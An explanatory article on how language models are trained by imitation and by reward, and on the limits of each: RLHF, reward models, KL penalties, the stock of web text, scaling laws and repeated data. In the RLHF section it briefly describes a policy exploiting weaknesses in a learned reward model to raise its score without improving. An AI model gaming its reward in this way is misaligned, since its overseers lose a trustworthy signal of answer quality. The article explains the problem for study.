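# The limits of imitating human text and of optimising learned reward models in language model training

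## How do imitation and reward each enter the training of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two ways. The first is imitation, which adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match text that people have written. In the second, the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in both ways.

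Imitation is limited by the amount of text people have written, since a model learns less and less from repeated passes over the same text. Training on reward is limited by the accuracy of the scores, which usually come from a second model that predicts what people would prefer. These predictions are imperfect, so optimising too hard for high scores makes the answers worse.

### Predicting the next token

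Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of one exercise. The model receives the beginning of a document and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then looks at the token the writer actually put there and shifts the parameters so that this token would have had a higher probability. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the stages after pretraining, gives the quantity that training minimises:

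loss = −Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it based on the tokens before it. Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss and usually report it as an average per token. A lower loss is better because it means the model assigned higher probability to what people wrote.

In a simplified example, only three tokens can follow the words "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "a" 0.3 and "located" 0.2. If the next token in the document is "Paris", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it is "located", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The loss would be infinite if the model had given the next token a probability of zero, so the model has to give some probability to everything that writers occasionally do.

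Suppose 70 per cent of writers continue with "Paris", 20 per cent with "a" and 10 per cent with "located". The model's average loss is then 0.7 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.887. If the model had given each token a probability equal to its frequency among the writers, the average would have been 0.802, the lowest possible. This minimum is the entropy of the writers' choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Training can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.085.

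Next-token prediction counts as imitation learning because the model that scores best is the one that reproduces the human distribution, errors included. The training objective has no term for truth or usefulness, so if one writer in ten gets some fact wrong, and nothing earlier in the text distinguishes those writers from the rest, the ideal predictor also gets it wrong one time in ten.

A model fresh from pretraining, usually called a base model, continues a prompt with text like that in its training data. Lambert gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an international convention on plant breeders' rights and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model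 further, names Bush, gives the dates of the two terms and stops. Both models produced the right name, but the base model was continuing something that looked like a web page, and web pages often ramble. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes more generally that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

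### Imitating chosen answers

The easiest fix is to train the model to imitate better-chosen text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training with the same loss. They compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions.

Imitation trains a model on example answers, and the demonstrator who writes them can be a person or another model. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to fine-tune GPT-3, the first step towards a model they called InstructGPT. Lambert now puts a good fine-tuning set at around a million prompts and reports that large sets of machine-written answers work best on most tasks. Tülu 3, for example, learned mostly from answers by other models, including GPT-4o.

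Good answers take a lot of effort to write, and for some qualities it is hard to say what the right answer would be. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) mention tone, politeness and harmlessness in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. They observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A demonstration also gives no information about which answers to avoid.

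### Turning comparisons into a score

In their second step, Ouyang and colleagues filled that gap by having labellers rank several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. They used the rankings to fit a reward model. A reward model is normally a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that returns a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer together.

No labeller ever supplies that number. Labellers supply choices, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

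P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose the reward model scores answer a at 2 and answer b at 1. The formula turns this difference of 1 into a predicted probability of 0.73 that a labeller will prefer a. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. As in pretraining, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, here the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose a and 1.31 for b. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose a and 0.73 for b. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and with confidence therefore change it very little.

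The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The choices also don't record people's reasons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and suggested checking the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the choice alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The reward model has to infer from thousands of such choices which features to reward, and it may reward the wrong ones. The choices also come from particular people.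 Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly that their procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than those of people in general.

### Optimising against the score

Once developers use this score to train a model or select its answers, it becomes a proxy reward, a stand-in for the standard they care about, which researchers call the gold reward. They can raise the proxy reward in two main ways.

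Best-of-n sampling is the simpler way to use a reward model. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, best-of-4 returns the first. The language model's parameters don't change, so it has to generate n answers again for every new prompt.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which in this setting is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The same four scores average 0.425, and a basic version of the method subtracts that average from each, leaving +0.275, −0.125, +0.075 and −0.225. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely, each in proportion to its remainder. This makes bad answers useful for training, although they would not be useful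 as demonstrations. The changed policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the cycle repeats.

Ouyang and colleagues ran this third step on 31,000 prompts without human-written answers. They used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In 85 per cent of comparisons between models with 175 billion parameters, their labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3. The labellers also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

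Both methods favour whatever the reward model scores highly, and that includes its mistakes. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy under no restraint may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for moving. The charge depends on the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀:

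KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it becomes large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. Because nobody can list every possible answer, training software draws answers from the new policy and averages the difference between the two log-probabilities. The leftover 0.085 in the example about Paris was also a KL divergence, of the writers' distribution from the model's. Practitioners often call KL divergence "KL distance", but it isn't a true distance because swapping the two distributions generally changes the result.

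With the penalty in place, training looks for the policy that maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is a number that the developers choose. Imagine a prompt with only two possible answers, to which the starting policy gives even odds. The reward model scores the first at 1 and the second at 0, and β is 0.5. Moving to 90 per cent on the first answer lifts the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37, which leaves 0.72 after the penalty. Moving on to 99 per cent adds a little reward but raises the KL divergence to 0.64, and the total drops to 0.67. The best point lies at about 88 per cent. With β at 0.1 it would lie above 99.99 per cent. In general, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

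β controls how far the policy follows the reward model but does not affect whether the reward model is right. If the two scores were swapped, the same arithmetic would lead the policy to give the worse answer a probability of 88 per cent.

### Rewards from checks, and current practice

Some tasks need no model of human preference because a program can check the model's output and assign a verifiable reward. The program might compare the model's answer to "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" with 77 and return 1 or 0, or run unit tests on code the model has written. Other tasks fall in between, such as medical and legal questions for which another language model grades the answers. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) call these questions "semi-verifiable" in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*.

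The 2022 recipe went through imitation and then reward, once each. Developers now alternate them. Lambert's account of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, has four steps:

1. fine-tuning on more than 100,000 filtered samples of reasoning;
2. a long run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards;
3. fine-tuning again, on about 800,000 samples, many of them the model's own better answers;
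4. a last round of reinforcement learning that mixes verifiable rewards with reward models.

The reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. That share has since been rising across the industry.

By late 2026 several developers were training separate specialists, for instance in mathematics or coding, and then merging them through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the specialists, its teachers, assign to them. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each. Imitation comes last in this recipe, and the student imitates models that were trained with reward. Lambert adds that developers are far from unanimous about the recipe. The companies behind the leading closed models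 do not publish theirs in full, so most of the detail comes from models whose parameters are public.

Learned rewards are still used wherever no check exists, and they are subject to Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For a reward model, this means over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off and then falls. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model.

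Two questions remain. How much more can a model learn by imitation, given the text that exists and the abilities of the people who wrote it? How far can developers optimise a learned reward before the model's answers get worse? The two limits may be connected, because a developer who gains little from more text has a reason to rely more on reward.

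## How much human-written text is left to train on?

The public web holds many times more text than any of the training sets discussed below, but much of it, such as spam and repeated text, is useless for training. The best-known estimate of the useful part comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made a first estimate in *Will we run out of data?*. In 2024 they replaced it with a much larger one of about 300 trillion tokens, which allows for training on the same text more than once.

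### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web documents, looked up how many results Google reported for each word, and scaled up. For example, if a word occurs in one document in a thousand and Google reports 250 million pages that contain it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

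An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, so 250 billion pages contain roughly 440 trillion tokens. All three inputs are uncertain. A simulation that drew each one from its plausible range gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They also counted about 130 trillion tokens in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets draw on. For the whole web, including the posts and messages that search engines can't reach, they estimated how much text internet users uploaded each year and added up the years, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens.

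Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted their count for quality and reuse. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they estimated that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without making the model much worse. Experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had implied that training on a dataset repeatedly could increase its effective size by a factor of 3 to 15 at most. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5 because higher values would take a wasteful number of passes.

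As a rough calculation, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens is 102 trillion, and allowing for threefold reuse raises that to 306 trillion. Epoch AI estimates 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and estimates that reuse multiplies the supply by two to five. Dividing 300 trillion by that factor leaves only about 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text. The difference matters because a model learns less from each further pass over the same text.

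### The projected date

To estimate when developers would use all this text, Villalobos and colleagues also projected the size of training sets. The largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. One projection continued that trend.

The other started from compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D tokens needs C = 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget can buy a larger model or more text, and experiments by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

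D = √(20C / 6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 410 trillion tokens, close to the projected stock by the time anyone could afford such a run. Averaging the two projections gave a median of 2028 for the year when the stock would be fully used, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

Developers will use up the stock of human-written text sooner if they train small models on extra text. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with many users may accept a less efficient training run to get one. For the same compute, it could train 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens or about 45 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion. The smaller model gets 100 tokens per parameter, five times the balanced ratio, and uses √5 (about 2.2) times as much text. Epoch AI calculated that fivefold "overtraining" would bring full use forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025.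 Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tenfold.

Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used all the human-written text, because they could still train larger models on the same text. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, this could bring gains equivalent to up to about a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

In 2022 the institute wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, partly because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high quality. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could beat curated collections of books and papers, which raised that count fivefold. Allowing for reuse raised it again.

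### What developers have disclosed since

The forecast window opened in 2026, so the forecast can now be checked against what developers report. Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* collects developers' statements about models with public parameters, up to February 2026. For later models, Kili Technology's *Data Story* reports the figures from DeepSeek's technical report on V4, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the company's training data in unusual detail.

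| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Percentage of 300 trillion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 | 13 | Tramel |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 | 12 | Tramel |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 25 | 8 | Tramel |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5, partly images | 10 | Tramel |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | 10 | Tramel |
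| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | 11 | Kili Technology |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 30 | 10 | Microsoft AI |

None of these training sets comes close to using all the available text, and some of the totals include machine-written text. NVIDIA's 25 trillion tokens include about 2.5 trillion that a model wrote or rephrased. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes a 17-trillion-token training set for which its supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens by machine. Microsoft used no machine-written text in pretraining and tried to filter it out of the pages it collected.

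Growth also seems to have stalled. At 2.4-fold a year, the 10 trillion tokens of 2024 would have grown to 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The disclosed training sets were larger than projected in 2025 but much smaller in 2026. One possible reason is a shortage of good text. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, mentions the increasingly limited supply of high-quality human data. But developers may also have found better uses for their compute, and we can't tell from the token counts alone which explanation is right.

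The bigger gap in the evidence is that the companies with the largest budgets mostly don't publish the sizes of their training datasets. OpenAI gave no size for GPT-4, Google gave none for Gemini Ultra, and Anthropic has published none for Claude. Google does give sizes for its smaller open models, Gemma. Tramel also lists the dataset sizes of older models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere as undisclosed.

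Compute can be used to estimate roughly how large the undisclosed training sets are. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, the formula above gives about 41 trillion tokens, which is similar to the disclosed sets. But the ratio of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models activate only a small part of theirs, and Microsoft AI puts the balanced ratio for its own model design of this type at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. At those ratios, the same compute gives 90 to 130 trillion tokens, or 30 to 43 per cent of the estimated stock. The undisclosed sets could therefore be several times larger than the disclosed ones, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

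Grok 4's training compute is also a hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to run out. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that level just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, which again gives a date in 2028.

### How fast supply and demand grow

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) state in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by a factor of 1.03 a year and pretraining compute by a factor of 4. They cite Villalobos and colleagues, and a 2024 study of training compute by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán.

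The growth factor of 1.03 is more precise than the evidence supports. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the total amount of web text grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. The 3 per cent probably comes from their estimates for the growth of text on an average page and of the number of internet users, which are both 2 to 4 per cent. The compute figure is now slightly out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts compute growth at fivefold a year since 2020.

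Comparing the 3 per cent annual growth in the supply of text with the four- or fivefold annual growth in compute also exaggerates the mismatch. Under the balanced rule, a developer spends part of any extra compute on a larger model, so the need for text grows only with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold in a year, the need for text grows about 2.2-fold. At that rate the need still doubles every ten months, while the supply takes 23 years to double.

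Faster growth of the web would hardly help. If it grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 10 per cent for a decade, the stock of text would end up about 2.4 times as large, but training sets have historically grown by that factor every year. Paying people to write more is also unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, therefore expect developers to move towards training larger models and repeating a fixed body of text.

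### Text that exists but goes unused

A developer can run short of text before using it all, because some of it is legally or technically closed. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which Microsoft's crawler obeys. Copyright restricts much of the rest. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open collection of text that is either free of copyright or under a permissive licence. It contains about 2 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of what Microsoft used. Developers can pay for access to some of the closed material. Microsoft, for example, has agreements with publishers for books and journals.

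Private text is a much larger reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Even if developers could use all of it, they would run out of text only about a year and a half later, because demand grows so quickly. The researchers doubt that developers will use it all, because training on people's messages would violate their privacy and invite lawsuits, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies control the platforms.

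Quality filtering removes the largest share of the pages that reach it. Microsoft's crawler fetched about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for policy, adult content and blocked sites reduced them to 794 billion, and removing exact copies left 423 billion. Removing near-copies left about 190 billion, of which 73 billion were in English. Microsoft then dropped the lowest-rated 70 per cent of the English pages and applied further rules, which left 4.6 billion for its general web collection, about 6 per cent of the deduplicated English pages. Separate pipelines recovered science and code pages that the general rules would have mishandled.

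Text on some subjects is scarce even after that effort. The same crawl yielded 76 billion tokens of English text related to mathematics and another 58 billion high-quality tokens in other languages. Together they would make up less than 0.5% of Microsoft's training set.

Text in a particular language can also run short. About 45 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, although another survey found that English makes up only 20 per cent of web content. If 5 per cent of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens are in Chinese, that is about 25 trillion tokens, and the quality correction would leave between 2.5 and 10 trillion. A training set the size of Qwen3's, 36 trillion tokens, could then be at most a little over a quarter Chinese without repetition. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. A model can learn mathematics or programming from English text and use it in Chinese,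 but English text is a poor source of Chinese idiom or local news.

The shortage of Chinese text may be partly due to limited access. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that Google's index and Common Crawl may both underrepresent the web outside the West, and neither would contain posts inside closed apps such as WeChat.

### Has most of it already gone?

Some researchers worry that AI may be approaching "peak data", the point at which good human-written text is effectively exhausted. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford's annual AI Index, reports this concern and projections that the point could come between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI gives the same range, so these projections should probably not count as separate evidence.

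Developers do not appear to have used most of the public text, on the central estimate of 300 trillion tokens. The largest training set in the table is 13 per cent of that estimate and 40 per cent of the low estimate, 100 trillion. It would exceed half only if there were as few as 60 trillion tokens of distinct text and Meta repeated almost none of its data. The conclusion is less certain for the undisclosed models, since 130 trillion tokens would exceed the low estimate.

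The claim is more plausible for the best text, which developers take first. Villalobos and colleagues point to an experiment by Max Marion and colleagues in which a model did best when trained on the top tenth of a web crawl. Adding the rest appeared to give no benefit over repeating that tenth. Consistent with this, Microsoft trained on some sources several times and left out billions of other pages.

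## Why does more of the same text teach a model less and less?

Developers can estimate the value of extra text with a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They described the loss these models reached with three terms:

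L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the runs. The formula became known as the Chinchilla law, after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that used about as much compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

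A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, since a small model can't represent every pattern in the text. B/D^β is the loss due to the limited amount of text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and E remains. With the published constants the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For Chinchilla itself this gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

E is called the irreducible loss because it comes from the unpredictability of the text. It is a minimum like the 0.802 in the example about Paris, but averaged over a whole body of text. A loss of 1.69 is equivalent to guessing among e^1.69, or about 5.4, equally likely tokens. Researchers call this number the perplexity and often report it instead of the loss.

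Researchers can't measure E directly, so they infer it from how the loss levels off. Its value depends on the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 1.84 for general web pages and 1.69 for educational pages selected from the same collection.

### What more fresh text is worth

The value of extra text depends only on the data term, B/D^β. The table gives the size of this term for three amounts of text that the model sees once, with the original constants and with corrected ones from 2024.

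| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 fit | Data term, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.037 |
| 20 trillion | 0.077 | 0.028 |
| 300 trillion | 0.036 | 0.011 |

Under the 2022 fit, going from 10 to 20 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.017. Adding another 280 trillion lowers it by only 0.041 more, and would take roughly the whole usable stock of public text. Each doubling of the text removes 18 per cent of the remaining data term but needs twice as much new text as the doubling before. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much text. Adding one token to a training set of 10 trillion lowers the loss about a nineteenth as much as adding one to a set of 1 trillion.

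The re-fit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original runs from the coloured points in a published figure. The 2022 constants fitted these runs badly for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had printed the exponent 0.2849 as 0.28, which overstates the data term by about 16 per cent at 10 trillion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of their lead authors later confirmed. The 2022 constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was the best balance, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants give about 20, in line with the team's other two methods.

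The re-fit therefore describes those runs better, and it roughly halves the gain from the first doubling, to 0.008. But both columns are extrapolations. The largest run in the data had 500 billion tokens; 10 trillion is 20 times that, and 300 trillion is 600 times. The two fits also differ by 0.12 on E, which is more than the whole data term at 10 trillion tokens in either fit. *Skaling* (2026) compares scaling laws on several sets of runs. In one set, the Chinchilla law's error was about two and a half times as large on runs with more data than the fitted range as on runs within it. In another, the error did not grow. The third decimal place of these estimates probably means little, but the steady shrinking of the gains is well supported.

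Eric Michaud has developed one explanation for these shrinking gains, and Xu and colleagues draw on it. It treats a language model as a collection of separate skills, some needed often and some rarely. Suppose a model has to see a pattern 1,000 times to learn it. After 10 trillion tokens, it has learned every pattern that occurs at least once in 10 billion tokens. Another 10 trillion tokens add the patterns that occur between once in 10 billion and once in 20 billion. There may be many of these, but each improves so few predictions that the average loss hardly falls.

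### What a second pass is worth

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested the effect of repeating text. They trained about 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, some for hundreds of epochs (passes through the same text).

Their formula rests on the idea that a model has already learned part of what a text contains, so each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before. Adding up the passes and simplifying gives the effective amount of data, D′:

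D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The researchers then replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla law and made a similar correction for models too large for their data. Their runs gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the last.

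For four epochs, R is 3, and the formula gives 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) = 3.73. Training on a text four times is therefore worth about as much as training once on 3.73 times as much fresh text. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.6 times as much fresh text, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4 times as much.

The first of these figures has good support. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. Many developers have since treated four passes as a safe limit.

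The formula is less reliable for heavy repetition because it lets the benefit of another pass shrink to zero but not below. Further passes did harm in some experiments, including runs with 44 epochs where the loss started to rise midway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and excluded runs that had clearly got worse from the fit. They expected that better regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data, could prevent the damage.

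### When repetition does harm

A model that has memorised its training text predicts that text very well and new text worse, which is called overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues measured how much overfitting from repeated text raises the loss. They trained models of nine sizes, from 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss of the other runs as if every repeated token had been fresh. They subtracted this prediction from the actual loss to get the increase due to repetition.

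This cost grew with the size of the model and shrank with the amount of distinct text. It also grew faster than the number of repeats, so each extra epoch did more damage than the last. An effective-data formula can't reproduce that pattern, however its constants are set, because in it a repeated token is at worst useless. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty. The simplest version is

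L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where P measures how easily a given way of training overfits. With a single extra constant, this accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in loss among the runs with repetition, against 58 per cent for the effective-data formula. A version with four extra constants, which lets the damage accelerate, reached 99 per cent.

For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens, the simple version with the constants from these experiments gives a loss of 3.90 after one epoch, 3.36 after four, 3.27 after eight and 3.36 again after sixteen. The loss is higher after sixteen epochs than after eight because the penalty rises by 0.23 while the data term falls by only 0.15.

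The researchers then calculated the best model size and number of epochs under each law for three combinations of text and compute, and trained the models. The "overfitting penalty" rows use the version with four constants.

| Distinct tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
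| | | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Effective data | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| | | Overfitting penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The penalty law gave the best model each time. The last two groups use the same amount of text, and doubling the compute made the model worse under the other two laws. Under the penalty law, the extra compute went into a model three times as large, trained on the text for only three passes.

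This contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who had recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the 2023 study's basic Chinchilla constants, which came from DeepMind's runs and explained only 71 per cent of the variation among the study's own single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues re-fitted the constants to those runs, they explained 99 per cent of the variation and the recommendation reversed. However, Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, using 25 billion distinct tokens, and a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law called for reached a lower loss than one of the size it called for. Their test used 50 times as much text as the largest of the 2026 tests, so I would not call the matter settled for large runs.

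Other recent work also finds that the original law fails when text is repeated. That law adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so a shortage of text should harm small and large models equally. Xu and colleagues found that it harmed large models more, and proposed a law in which the two quantities interact. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds an overfitting term that grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of text. Across nine sets of runs, the resulting law made the best predictions in 16 of 18 tests beyond the range it was fitted to.

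### Getting more out of the same text

The main remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter then stays large only if updates from the text repeatedly push it away from zero, which makes it harder for the model to memorise details that occur once. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P from 0.023 to 0.007.

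In single-epoch runs, strong weight decay raised the loss at every compute budget, so it helps only when a developer has much more compute than text. With 250 million distinct tokens, runs with and without it performed equally well at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At three times that compute, the better choice of model and epochs reached a perplexity of 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 without it.

In the same experiments, the fitted value of E rose from 1.84 at the usual weight decay to 2.05 at a weight decay of 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. The text had not become any less predictable, so a fitted E partly reflects how the researchers trained the models.

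In September 2025, Kim and colleagues at Stanford fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With ordinary weight decay, extra epochs and extra parameters both stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75.

They then tuned the weight decay, the number of epochs and the size of each update together for each model size. The largest models did best with eight epochs and a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Every increase in size now lowered the loss, which followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. A single model trained this way would therefore approach a loss of 3.43 as it grew, but never go below it.

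An ensemble can get below a loss of 3.43. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with a different random starting point and order of the text, and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough. One explanation is that a single model tends to learn only some of the useful features in the text, and separately trained models learn different ones. Consistent with this, the best members for a large ensemble were individually overfitted, with twice the epochs and half the weight decay of the best single model. With an unlimited number of these 300-million-parameter members, the estimated loss was 3.27, falling to 3.17 if the members could also grow without limit.

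To reach 3.17, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or about 1 billion tokens. That estimate comes from curves fitted to only four model sizes and at most five ensemble members, and then extrapolated to infinity. The best ensemble actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text, which is a smaller but much firmer saving.

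An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced that computation by training one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone, which kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

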